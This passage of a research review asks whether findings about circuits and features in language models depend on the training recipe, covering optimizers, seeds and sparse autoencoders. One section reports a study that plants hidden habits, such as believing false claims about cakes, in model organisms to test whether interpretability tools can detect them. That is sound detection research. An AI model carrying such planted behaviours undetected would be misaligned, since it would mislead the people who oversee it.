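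"The Clock and the Pizza" states that small changes to hyperparameters can change the algorithm a network learns for modular addition, but the hyperparameters it varies belong to the architecture. All its transformers used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 2, so the results give no evidence that the training recipe affects whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm. The length of training may matter, however, since one network with ordinary attention showed a pizza-like pattern early on that later faded.

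### One family of circuits, different members

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested it on seven tasks that generalize modular addition. In one, a network takes two rearrangements of five objects as input and must output the rearrangement that results from doing both.

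They concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement by matrices and multiply them. The simplest such matrix is a single number, +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Multiplying the numbers for two rearrangements gives the correct number for their combination, but this only narrows 120 possible answers to 60. Larger matrices can identify the answer exactly. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one set for each frequency.

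Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the five-object task with different random seeds. The networks differed in which sets of matrices they learned and how many. Most learned the even-or-odd numbers and a set of 4-by-4 matrices, and none learned the 6-by-6 set. Transformers consistently learned fewer sets than MLPs. The researchers call this weak universality, because the circuits come from one family but different networks learn different members of it. The main runs used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Networks trained with dropout could also grok these tasks.

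Stander and colleagues later studied the same task under identical training conditions but interpreted the networks differently. They found circuits built on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. Because the training was the same, this disagreement is about how to interpret the networks and isn't evidence about the effect of training settings.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to unify these interpretations. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. Since 91 is 7 times 13, a number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a coset, and the two cosets share only one number.

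A prime modulus has no factors besides 1 and itself, but waves of different frequencies can still narrow down the answer. Modulo 7, a ReLU neuron that follows a wave of frequency 1 centred on 0 is active for the inputs 6, 0 and 1. At frequency 3, it is active for 0, 2 and 5. Only 0 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets, and argue that the clock and pizza circuits are two ways of carrying out this procedure.

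They also estimated how many frequencies a network needs. With about $\ln n$ randomly chosen frequencies for modulus $n$, the correct answer has a 50% chance of outscoring every other answer by at least 15% of its own score. For $n = 113$, $\ln n$ is about 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues varied the training settings much more than the earlier studies did. They trained MLPs and transformers of one to four layers at ten learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0025, and with L2 penalties from 0.001 down to nearly zero, using ten random seeds for each combination. They then replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. Across much of this grid, all ten networks still answered every sum correctly.

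The wave-like neurons are therefore a robust finding, at least under Adam, the optimizer used for every network. The claim of a shared algorithm is weaker than it sounds because, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies their definition. The definition therefore cannot distinguish between networks that combine their waves differently. The L2 penalties are also hard to compare with the weight decay of 1 or 2 in the earlier studies, because Adam rescales an L2 penalty, while AdamW applies weight decay without rescaling it.

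The number of frequencies a network learns varies more. An MLP learns all of the roughly $n/2$ possible frequencies if it has one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each input number, but only a handful if it has learned embeddings or more layers. McCracken and colleagues found that training settings could also shift the average number, but could not explain how.

### Whether clocks and pizzas are really different

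In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much of the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's inputs form across all pairs of numbers. In both clock and pizza networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, the shape was a flat disc, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Averaging two points on a circle produces this shape, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that true clocks do not occur in practice.

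But they measured the neurons' inputs, while much of the evidence from Zhong and colleagues concerns the outputs. One measure Zhong and colleagues used is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends strongly on the difference $a - b$, as in a pizza, and higher if it does not. It was 0.17 for their pizza example and 0.85 for their clock example. Two networks can start with the same disc and still process it differently, so the newer result narrows the difference between pizzas and clocks but does not remove it.

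An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus (the surface of a ring) that needed four directions, while the MLP that added them formed a disc. Both had the same learning rate and penalty, so the architecture caused this difference. The clock and pizza networks formed matching discs despite having different learning rates and penalties, which is mild evidence that the disc does not depend on those settings.

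| Study | What changed | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | attention, width, depth, activation function, seed | AdamW |
| Chughtai and colleagues | task, architecture, width, seed; dropout in some runs | AdamW |
| McCracken and colleagues | modulus, architecture, depth, width, seed, learning rate, L2 penalty, batch size | Adam |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | architecture, depth, seed; learning rate and L2 penalty along with architecture | Adam |

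### The few tests with other optimizers

Unlike these four studies, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) compared different optimizers, using a two-layer fully connected network. Plain gradient descent without regularization produced the same wave-like features as AdamW, so for this architecture the features depend on neither Adam nor weight decay. Gromov also derived a formula for weights that solve the task, so the comparison does not rely only on the features looking alike.

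*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares many more optimizers, on addition modulo 31 with three seeds each. It measures how widely a circuit is spread over the neurons, with lower values when the circuit is concentrated in fewer neurons. The value was 0.595 with Adam, 0.524 with Muon, and between 0.470 and 0.613 with RMSProp, Lion, Shampoo and three others. The paper attributes the concentration to unequal updates, since neurons that receive larger updates come to dominate the circuit. An optimizer that normalizes each neuron's update separately made the circuit more robust.

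Adam and Muon thus differ little on this measure, although Dragutinović and colleagues found that Muon divided a task between attention heads differently from SGD. The measure covers only how the work is distributed, so two networks with the same value could still use different algorithms. No published study seems to have compared how often different optimizers produce the clock and pizza algorithms.

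No study seems to have traced the same circuit in matched language models trained with different optimizers, so the evidence on language-model circuits comes mostly from changes to regularization. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem the sense in which large models trained differently learn similar representations. One obstacle it names is that available similarity measures compare different aspects of the representations.

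### Backup heads and dropout

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had previously contributed little began copying the name. The researchers called these backup name movers.

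Dropout was a plausible cause of GPT-2's spare heads, because it encourages redundancy and OpenAI trained GPT-2 with it. But GPT-2's dropout removes individual activations and attention weights, not whole heads, so it encourages spare heads only indirectly.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested larger removals in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), disabling whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. The model had been trained without dropout, yet a later attention layer often compensated for part of the loss. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

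Self-repair therefore does not require dropout. Dropout may still strengthen it, or GPT-2's backup heads might not exist without dropout. The two studies used different models and tasks, and one removed heads while the other removed layers. A direct test would be to train GPT-2 small with and without dropout to the same loss, disable the name movers in both models, and compare how much of the preference remains.

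Later work found that self-repair can also happen without backup components. In 2023 McDougall, Conmy and colleagues described a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a word's score when the word appears in the text and earlier heads already predict it. For example, if earlier heads add 5 to the score of "Mary" and this head subtracts 2, the total is 3. If the earlier heads are removed, this head has nothing to suppress, so the total is 0. The score therefore drops by 3 instead of 5, although no other head has taken over the job. They attributed 39% of the self-repair in the name task to this mechanism.

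The final normalization layer can also contribute to self-repair. Removing a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalization scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated in 2024 that this can restore up to 30% of a removed head's direct effect. A training recipe could therefore change the amount of self-repair by changing activation sizes, without changing the number of backup heads.

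### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning means that a model uses examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Induction heads are one mechanism for it. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts "B".

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues studied how long this ability lasts. They trained small transformers to label a handwritten character that followed a sequence of labeled ones. The sequence usually included another example of that character, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the sequence or memorize it in its weights.

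The researchers gave the characters new labels within the sequence, so that only a network that read the labels from the sequence could answer correctly. The network's ability to do this appeared early in training and later disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. A researcher who examined only an early checkpoint would have described a circuit that the final network no longer used.

Adding L2 regularization made in-context learning last longer. The explanation may resemble the one Varma and colleagues gave for grokking, since a copying mechanism probably needs smaller weights than storing a label for every character.

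In 2024 Anand, Lepori and colleagues reported that repeatedly resetting a network's token embeddings during training preserved a form of in-context learning that works on unfamiliar tokens. The embeddings kept changing, so the network could not come to rely on memorized facts about particular tokens.

In a 2025 study by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, the strategy that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid that relied on memorized pairs of characters and labels but still needed the correct label to appear in the sequence. This strategy shared parts with the in-context circuit and helped it form before displacing it, so the two did not only compete. In-context learning persisted in one version of the task, which shows that its persistence depends on the data as well as the regularizer.

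These networks were small, and their data made memorization unusually useful. Ordinary language models can still learn from their prompts at the end of training. Weight decay may contribute to this, but the variety of their training text is at least as plausible a reason, since a fixed table of labels cannot predict most of it.

### Circuits made small on purpose

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each optimizer step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then searched for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

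These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with a similar loss, so circuit size depends on the training recipe. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

This shows that a simple circuit is enough for the task, but an ordinary model may do it differently. Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. Some changes to a feature in the sparse model, once translated, had the expected effect in the ordinary model. This is early evidence that the two models share features, but it does not establish that the ordinary model connects them in the same way.

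Ordinary training can also produce circuits with few neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for subject-verb agreement. They also studied questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from the city to its state, and changing them changed the answer.

A neuron in a sparse model may have only a few connections, while each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has about 12,000 weights linking it to the residual stream, so 200 neurons have about 2.5 million. A researcher can follow every connection in the sparse model's quotation-mark circuit by hand, but can only summarize those of the 200 Llama neurons. But sparse training is very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

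## How to test whether a finding depends on the training recipe

Most findings about the insides of language models come from a few model families, above all GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama. If the developers trained these models in similar ways, replicating a finding in all four is weak evidence that it holds under other training recipes.

### The recipes of the most studied models

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports almost every setting of its models, which were trained with Adam. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports AdamW for the largest Llama 3 model and similar recipes for the smaller ones. Researchers who retrain GPT-2 often use nanoGPT, a public program for reproducing it. According to *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), nanoGPT and the first Llama models share a set of AdamW settings,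 though OpenAI may have used others for the original GPT-2.

The pre-training section of *Gemma 2* (2024) covers only changes from Gemma 1 and names no optimizer. One change was distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's next-token probabilities. The developers trained the 2B and 9B models this way, but not the 27B model. They also made the chat versions by averaging several models fine-tuned with different settings, so those versions have no single recipe.

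The best-known large open models trained with Muon are Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives detailed settings for a Muon variant called NorMuon.

| Model | Optimizer | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, first Llama models | AdamW | $\beta_1$ = 0.9, $\beta_2$ = 0.95, weight decay 0.1 |
| Pythia | Adam | the same betas, weight decay 0.01, no dropout, learning rate from 0.001 (smallest model) to 0.00012 (largest) |
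| Llama 3 405B | AdamW | learning rate 0.00008, falling to 1% of that over 1.2 million steps |
| Gemma 2 | not named | distillation for the 2B and 9B models |
| IMU-1 | NorMuon | learning rate 0.0235 for matrices, 0.007 for embeddings and biases |

The 16 Pythia models differ in size, learning rate, and whether the developers removed duplicate texts from the data, but they otherwise share one recipe. A finding that holds in all 16 has therefore been tested on little more than one recipe. Testing it on Llama 3 as well would add different settings, but not a different kind of optimizer.

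Kimi K3 does add one, but it also differs from Llama in its data, architecture and size. A finding that holds in both models holds despite all these differences, but if it fails in Kimi K3, any of them could be the reason.

Biderman and colleagues trained the Pythia suite twice, and both versions are public, so one comparison requires no new training. The learning rate of the 6.9B and 12B models fell to zero by the end of training in the first version and to a tenth of its peak in the second. The change is small, and the developers got essentially the same results on both versions in their own analyses, but few such pairs exist at this size.

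### Four tests in order of cost

An apparent finding can reflect the choice of coordinates, the analysis tool, or a real mechanism that forms only under some training recipes, and no single test checks for all three.

| Test | What has to be trained | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate a finished model | nothing | claims that hold only in one set of coordinates |
| Change the random seed | new autoencoders or new networks | results of the analysis tool or of chance |
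| Use a random network | new autoencoders | results that appear without any learning |
| Change one training setting | many small networks | mechanisms that depend on the recipe |

The first test rotates the residual stream and adjusts the neighbouring weights so that the predictions stay the same. Normalization layers often scale each coordinate separately, so one first multiplies those scales into the next weight matrix. With LayerNorm, one also moves the mean subtraction into the weights that write to the stream. After the rotation, a claim about a direction still holds if one rotates the direction too, but a claim about a specific coordinate, such as dimension 308, will fail.

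A finding can pass the rotation test and still depend on the training recipe, because the rotated model contains the same trained mechanism. If it fails, the finding depends on the axes, but Adam is only one possible reason.

The test can also mislead when the analysis involves training. An autoencoder trained with Adam on rotated activations may find different features because Adam treats the new axes differently, even though the network computes the same thing. To tell whether the rotation mattered, researchers need to know how much autoencoders differ when only the seed changes.

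### How much depends on the autoencoder's seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one feedforward block of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The language model was the same each time, so its training recipe cannot explain why the other features differed.

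Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 30% for Llama because the models and dictionary sizes differ.

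The unstable features were rarer and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many of the unstable ones. But together they covered similar regions of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise.

A small example shows how this can happen. One autoencoder might cover a three-dimensional space with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Another might use

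$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

These are also perpendicular and cover the same space, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so by the 0.7 rule none of the features reappears. Changing the seed would therefore invalidate a claim about any one feature but not a claim about the space.

The amount of data used to train the autoencoder matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 2 2B autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if the matching rule paired its input and output directions with the same feature in the other autoencoder and both cosines were above 0.7.

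| Autoencoder's training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the large one, so good reconstruction does not mean that the features are reproducible. Weaker matches between features can be meaningless. In one moderately matched pair, the first feature was automatically described as responding to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code. The 29% figure would be easier to judge next to the match between two autoencoders that were both trained on 500 million tokens and differed only in seed, since even those would not agree completely.

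Benchmark scores for sparse autoencoders can also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. At some settings, two benchmarks gave lower scores to autoencoders that had trained longer. A small difference in such scores between a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon would therefore be weak evidence that the models differ.

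Changing the language model's own seed costs far more. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training their suite with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. Comparing seeds helps identify which details are arbitrary, such as the coordinates of massive activations in Pythia-410m. But the runs all share a recipe, so agreement between them is not evidence that a finding holds under other recipes.

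Seed comparisons are still necessary as a baseline. Suppose autoencoders on an AdamW-trained and a Muon-trained network share 60% of their features, while two autoencoders on the same network share 75%. If autoencoders on two AdamW-trained networks with different seeds also share only 60%, the optimizer has made no visible difference, despite the 15-point gap. Cosines between features from separately trained networks are not meaningful, because the networks do not have the same coordinates. One can instead match features by checking whether they are active on the same tokens of the same texts.

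### What the same tools find in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so whatever an analysis finds in it must come from the data, the architecture or the tool. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several kinds of random network. Some random networks had the original weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix.

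A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature, and the feature's score was the accuracy of these judgments. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Features scored near chance in a control that gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared.

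The likely reason is that a random network still receives a consistent vector for each token. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random networks.

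This test detects artifacts of the tool, but a match with a random network does not prove that a finding is false. A trained network may have and use a feature for "the" even if a random network appears to have one too. On several measures, random networks with the same weight mean and variance as the trained model's matrices resembled the trained model more than its initial network did. A researcher who compared the trained model only with its initial network might therefore mistake an effect of weight size for an effect of learning. The test also cannot show what Adam does, because no optimizer has acted on a random network.

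### When equal behaviour hides different internals

Researchers often test interpretability tools by checking whether they can detect a known unusual behaviour in "model organisms", which are models trained to have that behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the result depends heavily on how the model organism was trained.

Researchers trained small OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models to have three harmless habits: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They instilled each habit in seven ways, using training data that included example conversations, documents about the habit, and pairs of better and worse answers. One version mixed the habit into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards. The researchers tuned the training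 so that versions of a model showed the habit about equally often, usually to within six percentage points.

The versions still differed widely in how easily four interpretability methods could reveal the habit. One method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it identified the habit 41% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16% of the time in models that had learned the habit by imitating a directly trained model's outputs. The versions with the habit mixed into the original training were usually among the hardest to interpret.

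Three orderings of the training data gave similar results, so chance does not easily explain the gaps. However, the researchers ran this check only for the cake habit, which was hard to detect in most versions.

The study mainly varied the training objective and the data, which are not part of the training recipe. It also used different learning rates and amounts of data to make the models behave alike, so some of the differences could come from those settings. It shows that models that behave alike can differ in how easy they are to read, but not that choosing AdamW or Muon causes such a difference.

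Fixes for unrealistic test models may not carry over to other setups either. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the traces that made such models easy to read. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed equal amounts of unrelated data and habit data, the activation oracle did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four.

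If a tool finds a circuit in an AdamW-trained model but not in a Muon-trained one, the second model may lack the circuit, or the tool may work less well on that model. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can plant the same known behaviour in both models and check whether the tool detects it equally well. This control isn't perfect, since planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, but without it a negative result is hard to interpret.

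### Retraining with one setting changed

Only retraining can show directly that a mechanism depends on the recipe. A fair comparison is difficult because each optimizer needs its own settings. *Muown* (2026) tried 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for Muon in a 124-million-parameter model. The best combination used a weight decay of 0.1, while the paper's modified version of Muon did best with none. Using the same weight decay for both would handicap one of them, but if each uses its best value, the runs differ in weight decay as well as optimizer.

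Settings other than those two also need tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists 14 settings for Muon in a 130-million-parameter model. The best run had a loss of 3.296. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training instead of the last 80% raised the loss to 3.334. Changing $\beta_2$ from 0.98 to 0.9 raised it to 3.317, even though $\beta_2$ is a setting for Adam, which trains only the parts of the model that Muon doesn't.

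Well-tuned optimizers may still end at different losses. In *IMU-1*, AdamW reached a training loss of 3.250 and NorMuon reached 3.156 on the same number of tokens. To compare the models' internals at equal loss, one could run NorMuon for fewer steps, with its own full learning-rate decay, so that it also ends near 3.250. The two models would then have seen different amounts of text, so it is best to compare them once at equal loss and once at equal data. A difference that appears in both comparisons is unlikely to come from the mismatch in loss or the mismatch in data.

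### What 81 small runs would cost

A grid of runs can compare optimizers both at shared settings and at each optimizer's best settings. Three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon), three weight decays, three learning rates and three seeds make 81 runs, or 27 per optimizer. The learning rates should differ between optimizers, since a good value for Adam may be much too low for Muon.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained their 12-million-parameter TinyStories model with Adam in under 15 minutes on one H100 GPU, and SGD needed about 16 times as many steps. If Muon takes as long as Adam and an SGD step takes as long as an Adam step, the costs are:

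| Optimizer | Runs | Time per run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 27 | 15 minutes | 6.75 |
| Muon | 27 | 15 minutes | 6.75 |
| SGD | 27 | 4 hours | 108 |
| Total | 81 | | 121.5 |

At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, this comes to about $365, almost 90% of which goes to SGD. Without SGD, the same budget would pay for 27 seeds per setting instead of three. That may be a better use of the money if the only question is whether findings carry over from Adam to Muon. SGD is more useful for testing whether Adam's separate scaling of each weight causes an effect.

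The experiment would probably take more compute than this estimate. SGD runs with a low learning rate may need far more than 16 times as many steps, and some may never reach the target loss. SGD performs closer to Adam when batches are small, so a different batch size could reduce the gap. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) searched learning rates and momentum values for both optimizers at several batch sizes, a much larger search than this grid. Analysis would also add compute, since three autoencoder seeds per network would mean training 243 autoencoders.

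Three seeds can reveal only fairly large effects. For two averages of three runs each, the difference must exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level:

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 2.3$$

In one of He and colleagues' experiments, the kurtosis of the standard model had a standard deviation of 21 between seeds, so a difference of less than about 48 could be due to chance. Pooling results from the different decays and learning rates makes the test more sensitive if the effect is similar in all of them. If a researcher measures 20 properties that the optimizer does not affect, about one will look significant by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the main measurements in advance or repeat any surprising result with new seeds.

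### From small models to large ones

If a circuit forms in the Adam runs but not in the Muon runs at the same loss, then training to that loss on that data does not guarantee the circuit. The grid can also show which setting is responsible and whether settings interact. For example, weight decay might matter only at high learning rates.

An experiment on a small model cannot show that a large model will behave the same way. Predicting children's stories doesn't require most of what a large model learns, so a 12-million-parameter model trained on them will lack many features and circuits under every recipe. Some phenomena also look different in small models, as massive activations did in McClendon and colleagues' runs. Short runs can also leave features overlapping that longer training would separate.

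Researchers often choose a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a wider one, where it may not work as well. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) argues that whether the learning rate transfers may depend more on weight decay than on muP, a widely used set of rules for scaling learning rates with width. Keeping a small model's settings could therefore make one optimizer look worse at a larger size only because it is no longer well tuned.

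To save compute, researchers can test only the settings that mattered at small scale, rather than the whole grid, at two or three larger sizes. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) follows a similar plan, with five seeds for its main comparison at 162 million parameters, three seeds for a comparison at 405 million, and further experiments at up to 3.4 billion. If an effect stays the same or grows with size, it is a reasonable basis for a prediction about large models. An effect that shrinks steadily may be absent from them, even if it is highly significant at 12 million parameters.
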